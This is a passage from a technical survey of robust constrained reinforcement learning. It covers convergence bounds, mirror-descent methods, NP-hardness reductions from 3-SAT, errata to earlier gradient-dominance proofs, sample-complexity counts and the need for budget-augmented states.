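The convergence theorem makes three assumptions. The error in the robust action values must shrink as $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ iterations. Every policy must visit every state with at least some fixed probability under its worst model, which a designer can arrange by starting runs in random states. Finally, the set must have a limited diameter $c$, meaning that any two models assign probabilities to an event after the same state and action that differ by at most $c$. RRPO then finds a policy with

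$$\text{lost reward}\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\right)+O(c),$$

and the same form of bound holds for the violation. The first term falls below $\varepsilon$ after about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ iterations. Each evaluation needs about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples, so the total is of order $\varepsilon^{-4}$.

The second term does not shrink as the algorithm runs longer. An earlier version of the paper omitted it because one step of the proof mishandled negative values, an error found during peer review. The term can be large even for a small $c$. For example, at $\gamma=0.99$, a machine that earns 1 at every step earns a discounted total of 100. A 1% chance per step of a permanent breakdown reduces this to about 50.

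Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm trained only on the nominal model should have the same kind of bound, so the theorem is no reason to prefer RRPO to ordinary CRPO. The support for RRPO comes from experiments, mainly the slippery grid, where it learned the longer, safer path. The discounted total of collisions and boundary crossings there had to stay below 0.2. The only comparison was with CRPO, which shows the value of planning for the worst case but not how RRPO ranks among robust methods.

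### Mirror descent on the policy and the model

The methods so far call an evaluator that finds the worst model afresh for every policy. Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, instead keep one current model and adjust it along with the policy. In terms of reward and safety, their Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,P,\lambda)=V_{r,P}(\pi)+\lambda\big(V_{u,P}(\pi)-b\big),$$

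with the same model $P$ in both terms. Each iteration has three parts:

1. The policy takes one or more mirror-descent steps to raise $L$, with a penalty for moving away from the previous iteration's policy.
2. The model takes steps that lower $L$ while staying inside the uncertainty set.
3. The weight $\lambda$ rises if the policy violates the constraint under the current model.

For a fixed model and weight, the first part is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward $r+\lambda u$. This avoids the best-response problem with two worst-case models, but the algorithm may fail to account for the model that makes the policy unsafe.

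A simplified version that starts with policy A, the crowded-street model $P_1$ and $\lambda=0$ stays there, even though A's safety under $P_2$ is only 3. A has the highest reward under $P_1$, so the policy does not change. Moving to $P_2$ would raise A's reward from 8 to 10, so the model does not change either. A's safety under $P_1$ is 7, above the threshold, so $\lambda$ stays at 0. Changing the model and the weight together would reveal the violation, but neither change alone lowers $L$. Bossens and Nitanda use a modified weight update, so their algorithm may not get stuck here.

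Their analysis assumes bounded costs, runs that can start in every state, and a convex uncertainty set that is s- or sa-rectangular. It also assumes a form of Slater's condition in which every model has some policy that meets the constraints with a margin $\zeta$, though this policy may differ between models. Bossens and Nitanda say that this condition implies a zero duality gap. The implication holds for a single model, but Ma and colleagues' two-state problem satisfies the condition with a convex, rectangular set and still has a gap of 0.027 at $b=0.1$. A shared model can only raise the Lagrangian, so the gap is at least as large in that case.

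The claimed error after $T$ iterations is of order $1/T$ with exact values and gradients, and $e^{-T}$ if the objective also includes an entropy term. With estimates from $T$ samples, the claimed error is of order $T^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many samples. The two faster rates are for the Lagrangian, while the sample-based result also covers reward and constraint satisfaction.

The constants can slow progress. In the sample-based version, the penalty for changing the policy has a coefficient of $2\gamma^2m/(1-\gamma)^3$ for $m$ constraints. With one constraint and $\gamma=0.9$, this is 1,620. An action whose total cost is 10 lower than another's then gains only about 0.6% in relative probability per iteration.

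Bossens and Nitanda's practical version, MDPO-Robust-Lagrangian, replaces these settings with a deep learning method. In tests on models from the uncertainty set, it achieved higher penalised return, which combines reward with a penalty for constraint violations, than robust versions of PPO with a multiplier and an earlier mirror-descent method, on average and in the worst case. A policy can score well on this measure while still breaking the constraint if it earns enough reward.

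## Proofs that the search is computationally hard

EpiRC-PGS evaluates one policy at a time and follows the gradient of its worst-case value. Its original guarantee depended on the claim that these steps never settle on a bad policy. In 2026 Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues gave a small example where they do. They also proved that no algorithm can efficiently find near-optimal policies in general, unless P = NP.

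### Three problems of different difficulty

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP differ, in which case no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. NP-hardness concerns the worst inputs, so many inputs may still be easy.

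Evaluating even one given policy is NP-hard if the uncertainty set is a general polyhedron, as Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) starts from this theorem. A construction in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why evaluation is hard. A chain of three uncertain moves, which succeed with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, has success probability $p_1p_2p_3$. If a random first step chooses among several such chains, and the payoffs at their ends supply the coefficients, the policy's value is a polynomial in the unknown probabilities. Evaluating the policy then requires minimising an arbitrary polynomial. Rectangularity rules this out because it does not let one unknown appear in several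 states.

Some non-rectangular sets are easier. *Non-rectangular Robust MDPs with Normed Uncertainty Sets* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a polynomial-time evaluation method for a class of sets bounded in an $L_p$ norm.

The other two problems are to find a near-optimal policy and to decide whether any policy meets the constraints. Earlier proofs left it unclear whether these problems are hard in themselves or only because evaluation is hard. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues therefore study cases where evaluation is easy, such as when there is a finite list of models. The table combines their results with the earlier ones. "Easy" means solvable in polynomial time to any chosen accuracy, for common sets.

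| Problem | One known model | sa-rectangular set | Finite list of models | General set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate a policy | Easy | Easy | Easy | NP-hard |
| Find a near-optimal policy, no constraints | Easy | Easy | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Decide whether one constraint can be met | Easy | Easy | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Decide whether many constraints can be met together | Easy | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

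### A trap with two models

The counterexample has a cost to minimise and no constraint. An agent moves between two resting states, $s_1$ and $s_2$. A third state, $s_+$, has a cost of 1 per visit. Runs start in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with probability 0.45 each and in $s_+$ with probability 0.1. The discount factor is 0.9.

Under model $P_1$, action $a_1$ moves the agent to $s_1$ or keeps it there, at zero cost. Action $a_2$ moves the agent to $s_2$ or keeps it there, but the agent must pass through the toll gate to get from $s_1$ to $s_2$. Model $P_2$ is the same with $s_1$ and $s_2$ exchanged.

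An agent that always takes $a_1$ incurs a cost only in runs that start at the gate, so its robust cost is 0.1. An agent that always takes $a_2$ also incurs a single cost, one step after the start, in runs that start in the wrong resting state. Its cost is $0.1+0.45\times0.9=0.505$ under either model.

The better policy lies behind a high barrier. If the agent takes $a_1$ with the same probability in both resting states, its robust cost is as follows:

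| Probability of $a_1$ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust cost | 0.51 | 0.58 | 1.11 | 1.94 | 0.81 | 0.10 |

Changing only one state's action does not help either. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities of $a_1$ in $s_1$ and $s_2$. Near "always $a_2$", the costs under the two models are roughly

$$J_{P_1}\approx0.505-0.04x+7.33y,\qquad J_{P_2}\approx0.505+7.33x-0.04y.$$

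Under $P_1$, the agent passes through $s_1$ at most once, and occasionally taking $a_1$ there delays the toll slightly, which lowers the cost by 0.04 per unit of $x$. Under $P_2$, the agent stays in $s_1$ until it takes $a_1$, which sends it to $s_2$, and it incurs the toll to return. The robust cost is the larger of the costs under $P_1$ and $P_2$. It rises for every small change in $x$ and $y$, so "always $a_2$" is a strict local minimum.

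Suppose gradient descent starts there with a step size of 0.01 and follows the gradient for $P_1$. The first step raises $x$ to about 0.0002 and leaves $y$ at 0, since a probability cannot be negative. $P_2$ is now the worst model, and a step along its gradient returns $x$ to 0 and raises $y$ to about 0.0002. The two probabilities keep alternating between these values. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues prove that for any small enough step size $\eta$, neither probability exceeds $3\eta$.

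In the earlier Lagrangian trap, the gradients of reward and safety cancelled each other. EpiRC-PGS avoids that trap by following one gradient at a time. This doesn't help here, because two models of a single cost give gradients in opposite directions.

### The mistaken step in earlier proofs

The earlier guarantees relied on subgradient dominance, the property that a policy which no small step can improve is close to globally optimal. For a robust cost $J$ it means that some constant $D$ satisfies, for every policy $\pi$,

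$$J(\pi)-\min_{\pi'}J(\pi')\le D\,G(\pi),\qquad G(\pi)=\min_{g\in\partial J(\pi)}\;\max_{\pi'}\sum_{s,a}\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi'(a\mid s)\big)g(s,a).$$

The set $\partial J(\pi)$ contains the gradient of every worst-case model at $\pi$ and all weighted averages of these gradients. $G$ measures the improvement predicted from these gradients. With one known model, the property holds for $D=1/((1-\gamma)\min_s\mu(s))$, provided that runs can start in every state. This formula gives $D=100$ in the toll example. But the policy "always $a_2$" has $G=0$ and a cost 0.405 higher than that of the best policy, so the property fails there for every $D$.

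Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues had tried to prove the property for every compact uncertainty set. Their first step, which is correct, considers one worst-case model at a time. In the toll example, each of the two gradients alone predicts an improvement of about 0.04, and multiplying by 100 gives 4.05, well above 0.405. The next step cites a minimax theorem to replace the minimum over these gradients with the minimum over their averages. But the equal average of the two gradients predicts no improvement, so the two minima differ.

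The erratum gives a simpler case in which one player chooses $y$ to minimise $xy$, and a second player then chooses $x$ between −1 and 1 to maximise it. The result is 1 if $y$ must be −1 or 1, but 0 if $y$ may also lie in between, because the first player then picks 0.

Qiuhao Wang, Chin Pang Ho and Marek Petrik had published a similar claim in 2023, but their proof contains a different error. The proof bounds the distance from the optimum by a sum of negated gradient entries. Because the costs are non-negative, the gradient entries are too, so the bound is never above zero. The bound could hold only for a policy that is already optimal.

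Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues at first acknowledged the errors in both proofs but gave no counterexample. In their erratum, they now cite the 2026 results and withdraw the main result of their ICLR 2025 paper. Toshinori Kitamura is the first author of both that paper and the refutation. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues also list Li and colleagues among those who treated such problems as subgradient-dominant. Li and colleagues had claimed that an actor-critic method finds a near-optimal policy for non-rectangular sets in about $\epsilon^{-4}$ iterations.

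### From a logical formula to a list of models

The hardness proof applies to every algorithm, including those that try to escape traps by restarting from other policies. It therefore implies that no efficient rule for choosing starting points works in general.

The proof uses 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. The input is a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues turn any such list into a robust MDP:

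1. Each variable becomes a state with two actions, "true" and "false".
2. Each clause becomes a state with three actions, one leading to each variable in the clause.
3. Each clause also becomes a transition model. Under the model for clause $m$, every run goes from the start to the state for clause $m$.
4. At the variable state, an action that satisfies clause $m$ leads to a free final state. The other action leads to a final state that costs 1 per step for ever.

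A stationary policy's action at a variable state cannot depend on which clause the run came from. The policy therefore gives each variable the same value in all models, as an assignment does. If some assignment satisfies every clause, the policy that uses its values has a robust cost of 0.

If no assignment does, randomising cannot avoid the cost. Given any policy, set each variable to "true" if the policy picks "true" with probability above one half, and to "false" otherwise. This assignment fails some clause, so under that clause's model the policy picks the wrong action with probability at least one half, whichever of the three variables it goes to. The costly state is three steps from the start, so the robust cost is at least

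$$\frac{0.5\,\gamma^3}{1-\gamma}.$$

An algorithm that always came closer to the optimum than this bound would solve 3-SAT, since one could evaluate its policy and check whether the cost is below the bound. At $\gamma=0.9$ the bound is 3.65 and no policy's cost can exceed 10, so even a rough approximation is NP-hard to find.

All runs in this proof start in the same state, but the gradient theorems require that a run can start in any state. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues point out that the problem stays hard, at a slightly smaller error tolerance, when every state has a small starting probability.

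The restriction to stationary policies matters more, because the proof does not extend to policies that may use their history. Such a policy could remember which clause it had visited and choose the right value for that clause alone, so it would incur zero cost under any model.

### Rectangular models with many constraints

The models in this construction do not form a rectangular set, because each model changes the transitions in several states together. The second reduction moves the clauses from the models to the costs. All transitions are now certain except at the start, where the opponent picks the clause state separately for each action. Each clause $m$ has its own cost function $c_m$, which is $1/(2-\gamma)$ per step in the state for clause $m$ and, from then on, in a variable state where the action satisfies the clause. If the action does not satisfy the clause, the cost is 1. In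 states unrelated to clause $m$, it is 0.

Each cost function now has its own worst model, as reward and safety do in the delivery example. At $\gamma=0.9$, a run that reaches the state for clause $m$ costs at least 9.09 from there on under $c_m$, while a run that reaches any other clause state costs at most 9. The opponent therefore sends the run to clause $m$ when the cost is $c_m$. These worst models together reproduce the list of models from the first proof.

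To get a constrained problem, require every one of these robust costs to be at most

$$b=\frac{\gamma}{(2-\gamma)(1-\gamma)}.$$

Some policy meets all these limits if and only if the formula is satisfiable. If it is unsatisfiable, every policy exceeds some limit by at least $\delta=\gamma^2/(2(2-\gamma))$. At $\gamma=0.9$, the limit is 8.18, and every policy for an unsatisfiable formula has a worst cost of at least 8.55. Deciding feasibility is therefore NP-hard even for sa-rectangular sets, whatever the objective.

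The table shows the error below which each reduction proves hardness.

| $\gamma$ | Largest possible total cost | Finite list, one cost | Rectangular set, many costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.65 | 0.368 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 48.5 | 0.485 |

The bound for rectangular sets stays below 0.5 however long the task is, so this proof does not rule out efficient algorithms with an error of, say, 5 out of 100. The proof also needs one constraint per clause, so longer formulas need more constraints. For a single constraint on a rectangular set, maximising robust safety alone is enough to decide feasibility, and standard methods do this efficiently. These reductions do not show how hard it is to maximise robust reward subject to that one constraint.

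### The penalised oracle inherits the hardness

The penalised robust value turns a constrained problem into a single maximisation, so an oracle for it would also have to solve the hard instances. Let $v_m(\pi)$ be the amount by which a policy exceeds the limit for clause $m$, or 0 if it does not exceed it. With several constraints the objective is

$$F(\pi)=V_r(\pi)-\lambda\sum_m v_m(\pi).$$

Set the reward to zero everywhere, and suppose that an oracle returns a policy whose score is within $\varepsilon_0$ of the highest.

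- If the formula is satisfiable, some policy scores 0, so the oracle's policy scores at least $-\varepsilon_0$.
- If it is not, every policy exceeds some limit by at least $\delta$, so the oracle's policy scores at most $-\lambda\delta$.

One robust evaluation per constraint gives the score. If $\varepsilon_0<\lambda\delta$, the two cases cannot overlap, so the score shows whether the formula is satisfiable. Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee this accuracy on every problem unless P = NP.

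The argument needs the gap $\delta$ because if an infeasible problem could miss its limits by only $10^{-50}$, an oracle with any ordinary error could not distinguish it from a feasible one. The gap depends only on the discount factor, so it does not shrink as the formula grows. The oracle's error $\varepsilon_0$ is small enough whenever $\varepsilon_0/\lambda<\delta$. At $\gamma=0.9$, $\delta$ is 0.368, so an error below 0.368 is enough with $\lambda=1$, and an error below 36.8 is enough with $\lambda=100$. With zero reward, $\varepsilon_0/\lambda$ is also the largest violation that the basic guarantee for penalties allows.

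The search remains hard even when Slater's condition holds. In the construction above, a feasible policy meets every limit with no margin. If each limit is relaxed by $\delta/2$, a satisfiable formula has a policy with a margin of 0.18 at $\gamma=0.9$, while an unsatisfiable one still forces a violation of at least 0.18. An algorithm that worked only when such a margin exists would still solve 3-SAT, because one could run it on any formula and check the policy it returned.

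The objective with a single adversary is equally hard. When the reward is zero, the adversary can choose the model for the failed clause, so the same two cases apply. For a finite list of models, one constraint is enough, and the gap at $\gamma=0.9$ rises to 3.65.

The best-response subroutine, which Zhang and colleagues left to an assumed improvement oracle, is also NP-hard when there are many constraints. In the rectangular construction, no policy can bring any of the $M$ costs below $b$, so their smallest possible sum is $Mb$ if the formula is satisfiable and at least $Mb+\delta$ if it is not. Minimising the sum is a best-response problem with zero reward and all weights equal to 1.

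### Whether RNPG's rate can stand

RNPG uses only robust evaluations, and Ganguly and colleagues claim that it finds a feasible, near-optimal policy in about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ iterations. An algorithm that achieved this rate on the rectangular instances above would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. The claim is therefore compatible with the hardness proofs only if the three assumptions of their theorem exclude the hard instances.

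The first assumption, that the optimal policy meets every constraint with a margin, does not exclude them, because relaxing the limits by $\delta/2$ provides that margin.

The second assumption, $\gamma p\le\beta p_0$ with $\beta<1$, limits how far any model can depart from the nominal one, but it doesn't exclude all hard instances. In these instances the opponent can send the run to any of $M$ clause states with certainty, so each state would need a nominal probability above $\gamma$. That is impossible at $\gamma=0.9$ with two or more clauses, but the reduction works for every discount factor. If $\gamma=1/(2M)$ and the nominal model picks a clause uniformly, the assumption holds with $\beta=0.5$. The gap $\delta$ is then about $1/(16M^2)$, which is large enough to resolve in a polynomial number of iterations.

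The third assumption can fail in this task, because it requires one policy to minimise the largest term in RNPG's objective from every state at once. Suppose a variable satisfies one clause when true and another when false. For a run that starts in this variable's state at $\gamma=0.9$, either fixed value costs 10 under the clause it fails to satisfy, while tossing a coin costs 9.55 under both. A policy that is best from every state must therefore toss a coin at every such variable. From the start of the task, this costs 8.55 under any clause made up of three such variables, whereas a satisfying assignment would cost only 8.18, so no policy is best both from the start and from these variables' states.

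The claimed rate is therefore consistent with the hardness proofs only because the third assumption removes the conflicts that make the problem hard. This does not close the separate gap in the theorem's proof. Ganguly and colleagues propose relaxing the second and third assumptions in future work, but dropping both entirely while keeping a polynomial rate is impossible unless P = NP.

### When gradient descent does work

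Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues also found two conditions that restore subgradient dominance, with the same constant $D$ as for a single model. Either is enough, provided that runs can start in every state:

- **A unique worst transition model.** For each policy, all the worst cases share one transition rule, though they may differ in their costs.
- **A robust action-value function.** Among the worst cases for each policy, one has action values at least as high as the others for every state and action.

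Both conditions prevent the conflict in the toll example. For "always $a_2$", the two models tie for worst, so the transition rule is not unique. The cost of taking $a_2$ in $s_1$ is 0.9 under $P_1$ and 0 under $P_2$, and the costs are reversed in $s_2$, so neither model has the higher action values everywhere.

The proof compares the current policy with the optimal one under each worst case. The difference between them is a sum of per-state improvements, weighted by how often the optimal policy visits each state. If all the worst cases share the same transition rule, they also share these weights, so averaging the gradients averages real improvements. If the transition rules differ, so do the weights, and the improvements can cancel in the average even though a better policy exists. Under the second condition, an action that improves on the policy according to the highest action values also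 improves on it in every other worst case.

The first condition holds when only the costs are uncertain, and when the agent minimises a convex function of its occupancy measure under a known model, a case that includes ordinary CMDPs. The second condition holds for sa-rectangular sets with one cost, because the opponent can make every state and action as bad as possible at the same time. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues extend this result to r-rectangular sets, in which every transition is a known mixture of $r$ next-state distributions and the opponent chooses each distribution separately.

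A designer can also enforce a unique worst case by penalising the opponent for moving away from the nominal model. A penalty proportional to the squared distance works even for non-rectangular convex sets if it is large enough, though a large penalty also weakens the opponent and makes the policy less robust. In general, the penalty does not guarantee a unique worst case for constrained problems. An objective such as RNPG's takes the larger of two worst-case values, and when they tie, each may come from a different transition model.

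Under either condition gradient descent needs on the order of

$$\frac{A^4S^2}{\varepsilon^{4}\,(\min_s\mu(s))^{4}\,(1-\gamma)^{18}}$$

steps for $S$ states and $A$ actions. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this bound by $10^{18}$, so it establishes convergence but gives no useful estimate of the running time. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues do not know whether the $\varepsilon^{-4}$ rate can be improved. With a single known model the rate is $\varepsilon^{-1}$.

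The main open case is s-rectangular sets. Dynamic programming solves these problems efficiently when there are no constraints, but nobody has shown whether gradient descent does. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues conjecture that it does and give an example that satisfies neither condition. The agent starts in a state with zero cost and has two actions. One keeps it there and the other sends it to a state with a cost of 1 per step forever, but the agent does not know which is which. Its best policy is to choose each action with equal probability, which makes the two possible models equally bad. The robust cost rises on either side of this policy and has no other local minimum, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a worse policy.

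### Fast algorithms without constraints

Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) proved a stronger positive result for unconstrained problems with sa-rectangular sets. In *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs*, they showed that policy iteration finds the exact optimum in strongly polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed. This means that the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the numbers of states and actions, not on how many digits the probabilities have.

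An $L_\infty$ set limits how far each probability may move, so the worst distribution is easy to find by moving probability from the next states with the lowest future costs to those with the highest. Suppose three next streets have future costs of 10, 5 and 0 and nominal probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With a radius of 0.1, the worst distribution is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which raises the expected cost from 6.5 to 7.5.

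Proving that policy iteration stops after few iterations is much harder. An earlier claim of polynomial time relied on converting the problem into a game in which each corner of the uncertainty set is an action for the opponent, but an $L_\infty$ set can have exponentially many corners. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues instead track the amounts of probability that the opponent moves between states, and bound the number of iterations with a combinatorial result about sums and differences of these amounts. Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, later proved a stronger version of that result, though the theorem on policy iteration does not depend on it.

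In May, Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues reduced the bound on the iterations needed to evaluate one policy from order $n^4\log^2n$ to $n^3\log^2n$ for $n$ states, and proved the same bound for $L_1$ uncertainty sets. Their method avoids counting the uncertainty set's corners by ruling out whole regions of the set.

These algorithms need a single worst-case total to optimise, but constraints and some other goals add more totals. Engelen and colleagues study robust regret, the most a policy can fall short of the best policy for the true model. Suppose an unknown slip $p$ between 0 and 1 affects a motor, and a calibration $c$ succeeds with probability $1-(p-c)^2$. If $c$ can be any multiple of 1/8, the best single choice is $c=0.5$, with a regret of 0.25 when $p$ is 0 or 1. In general, finding one policy with low regret is NP-hard even for sa-rectangular sets. The same model determines both the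 policy's value and the value of the best alternative, so an opponent choosing the model cannot maximise regret simply by making every transition as bad as possible.

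## The size of the policy class

The hardness proofs concern classes that contain every stationary policy. If the class is instead a short list, the oracle can evaluate each policy, discard those that miss the safety threshold and keep the one with the highest robust reward. The computation this takes grows in proportion to the size of the class, but a larger class requires little extra data.

### Counting policies

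In the delivery example, the loop computes twelve numbers, a reward and a safety value for each of three policies under each of two models. A problem with $n$ states and $m$ actions has $m^n$ deterministic policies, or about $1.1\times10^{12}$ with 20 states and 4 actions.

If the model is known and a computer evaluates a million policies per second, the loop takes 13 days. With 40 states there are $1.2\times10^{24}$ policies, and the same computer needs 38 billion years. The loop also misses every policy that randomises.

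### Counting scenarios

Often the designer can estimate each policy's value only by simulation. Let a scenario be one complete set of random outcomes, which fixes the next state for every step, state and action. A simulator can replay the same scenario with any policy.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a policy's average return over $n$ independent scenarios misses its true value by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The union bound adds up these probabilities for all policies in the class $\Pi$. The total is at most $\delta$ if

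$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The table uses an error of $\varepsilon=0.05$ and a confidence of 95%, so $\delta=0.05$.

| Policy class | Number of policies | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|---|
| A single policy | 1 | 738 |
| Delivery example | 3 | 958 |
| 20 states, 4 actions | $1.1\times10^{12}$ | 6,283 |
| 40 states, 4 actions | $1.2\times10^{24}$ | 11,829 |
| Network with a million 32-bit parameters | $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ | 4.4 billion |

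Going from 20 to 40 states squares the number of policies but less than doubles the number of scenarios required. For a large network, the logarithm of the number of policies is no longer small, but the union bound usually overstates the number of scenarios required because it doesn't account for similarities between policies.

The figure of about 6,300 depends on several assumptions:

- The returns stay between 0 and 1. If they range up to 10 and the error must still be 0.05, the designer needs 100 times as many scenarios.
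- All policies share the same scenarios. Recorded runs of a real robot don't allow this, because they do not reveal what would have happened after a different action. Without sharing, every policy needs its own 6,283 runs.
- The designer fixes the class before drawing the scenarios. The bound does not cover policies that someone adds after seeing the results.
- An error of 0.05 per policy is acceptable. The policy with the highest estimate can then be up to 0.1 worse than the best one.

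The figure also covers only one score under one model. Ten models with separate scores for reward and safety require 20 times as many estimates. Because the number of scenarios needed per model grows with the logarithm of the number of estimates, about 6,900 per model, or 69,000 in total, still keep each worst-case estimate within 0.05 of the truth. If the uncertainty set is infinite, this count does not apply, and the designer needs a formula that computes worst cases from samples of the nominal model.

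Sharing scenarios saves data but not computation. A computer that simulates a million runs per second needs about 220 years to replay all $1.1\times10^{12}$ policies in each of 6,283 scenarios.

### Few samples but a hard computation

In 2018, Dann and colleagues posed this contrast as a formal question in reinforcement learning. Their agent sees images that each identify one of a few hidden states, but it does not know how to infer the state from the image. An earlier algorithm, OLIVE, learns such environments from a modest number of runs by enumerating candidate value functions and eliminating those that contradict the data.

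Dann and colleagues asked whether standard oracles could replace this enumeration. Such oracles include a cost-sensitive classification oracle, which takes a list of observations with a cost for each action and returns a policy with nearly the lowest average cost, and a linear programming oracle, which finds the value function that maximises a linear objective under linear constraints. They proved that OLIVE cannot run on polynomially many calls to such oracles unless P = NP, because its search is NP-hard even when the states fit in a small table. In that case, the oracles run in polynomial time.

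The VALOR algorithm needs few samples and few oracle calls in environments whose hidden transitions are deterministic. Four actions over ten steps allow about a million action sequences, but with at most 20 hidden states per step there are only 200 states to learn. VALOR explores the sequences depth first. At each new point it uses the linear programming oracle to compute the highest and lowest values consistent with the data so far. If the two agree, VALOR treats the value as known and goes no deeper. This test can skip a state by mistake, so VALOR also runs the policy it has learned. If the return falls short of the prediction, it explores the sequences that occurred in those runs.

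VALOR is efficient only relative to its oracles. Dann and colleagues point out that cost-sensitive classification is NP-hard in the worst case, although ordinary classifiers handle it well in practice.

Their negative result concerns only OLIVE, and later algorithms avoid its search. The environments in their result are low-rank MDPs, with one dimension per hidden state, so Huang and colleagues' Opt-AC can learn them from regressions alone, even when the hidden transitions are random. However, Opt-AC needs a class of candidate models, whereas OLIVE needs only value functions. Opt-AC also needs a distribution that covers the important states. Rohatgi and Foster have since identified which kind of regression is necessary and sufficient.

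The same contrast appears for safety constraints under worst-case models, which none of these results covers. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, report that Ghosh's 2024 method needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples but relies on a policy optimisation oracle. They estimate that methods which evaluate one policy at a time need at least $\varepsilon^{-8}$ samples, because each of about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ updates requires new worst-case estimates. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants, these figures are 100 and 100 million samples.

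### What a smaller class loses

A designer can avoid the search by writing out a list of policies, for example ten controllers from earlier projects. The loop is then an exact oracle, and the hardness proofs do not apply as long as each evaluation is easy. But the best policy may not be on the list. If the delivery company had listed only A and C, the loop would return C with a reward of 3, although B is also safe and earns 5. Training one policy for each of many Lagrange weights does not reliably find the missing policies, because some policies are not optimal at any weight.

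Another restriction is to allow only deterministic policies, which are easier to test because they always do the same thing in the same state. This makes the class smaller but can make the search harder. Suppose a robot with one known model travels three legs and may hurry on each. Hurrying saves 6, 5 and 5 minutes and uses 3, 2 and 2 units of a risk budget of 5. The best deterministic policy hurries on the first two legs and saves 11 minutes. A randomised policy that always hurries on the last two legs, and on the first leg one time in three, saves 12 minutes on average and has an expected risk of 5.

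With more legs, finding the best deterministic policy is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Discounting doesn't change this, because rescaling the numbers for each leg cancels it. If the policy may randomise, the same task is a linear program.

Finding the best deterministic policy for a list of models is hard even without a constraint. Kitamura and colleagues credit Bagnell, Ng and Schneider with proving this in 2001. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives a short proof based on set partition, the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. For example, suppose a robot chooses "left" or "right" for each of the numbers 5, 4, 3 and 2. The number counts as reward under model $P_1$ if the robot chooses "left" and under $P_2$ if it chooses "right". The robust reward is the smaller of the two totals, so it reaches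 7 only if the choices split the numbers evenly, into 5 + 2 and 4 + 3.

In this task, a robot that tosses a coin for each number has an expected reward of 7 under both models, without any search. But randomising does not remove the difficulty in general, as the 3-SAT construction showed.

Most practical systems restrict the class to the policies that one neural network can represent. Such a class may contain no safe policy even when the task has one. Suppose a robot travels north or south with a hazard to its east or west. To avoid a hazard to the east, it should steer left when travelling north and right when travelling south, and the reverse for a hazard to the west. A network without a hidden layer computes the probability of steering left from a weighted sum of two inputs, direction of travel and side of the hazard. If the four situations are equally likely, such a network steers correctly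 less than 75% of the time, whatever its weights. If the required success rate is 90%, no policy in the class is feasible, although adding a hidden layer with two units would allow success rates arbitrarily close to 100%.

If a network is too small to represent a safe policy, even an optimisation oracle will return an unsafe one. A failed safety check can therefore mean that the policy class is too small.

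### When the current state is not enough

Enlarging the network does not help if the policy needs information that its input lacks. With one known model, or with rectangular uncertainty and no constraint, a policy that uses only the current state can do as well as one that also uses the history. Ganguly and Ghosh prove that this no longer holds when a problem has both rectangular uncertainty and a constraint.

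Their example can be pictured as a robot making a short delivery. Traffic control sends the robot along the main road, which earns a reward of 1, or through the park, which earns a safety of 1. Both routes lead to the same loading bay, where the robot can either hurry, which earns a reward of 1, or wait, which earns a safety of 1. The safety threshold is 1. The designer knows only that traffic control sends the robot through the park with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

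A robot that remembers its route can wait if it came by road and hurry if it came through the park. (The paper's text swaps the two cases.) Every run then has a reward of 1 and a safety of 1, whatever the probabilities. No policy can do better, because reward and safety add up to 2 in every run.

A policy that sees only the loading bay has to wait with the same probability $q$ after either route. Safety is lowest when the park has probability 0.4, so meeting the threshold requires $0.4+q\ge1$, or $q\ge0.6$. Reward is lowest when the road has probability 0.4, and is then at most $0.4+0.4=0.8$, which is 0.2 less than a policy that remembers the route can guarantee. Drawing one of these policies at random before the run would not recover the loss, because safety and reward depend only on the average of $q$.

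If the designer knew the probability of the park, the best $q$ would give a reward of 1 without any memory. The loss arises because the two worst cases are based on different probabilities of the park.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Ganguly and Ghosh therefore add one number to the state, the remaining budget $c$. It starts at the threshold $b$ and falls by the safety earned at each step. In the example, the budget at the loading bay is 1 after the road and 0 after the park, so the state now shows whether the robot still has to wait.

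The standard method for knapsack problems uses the same idea. It fills in a table backward from the last leg, with one entry for each combination of leg and remaining budget. With 40 legs and a risk budget of 100 units, the table has 4,040 entries, while there are $2^{40}$ ways to choose where to hurry.

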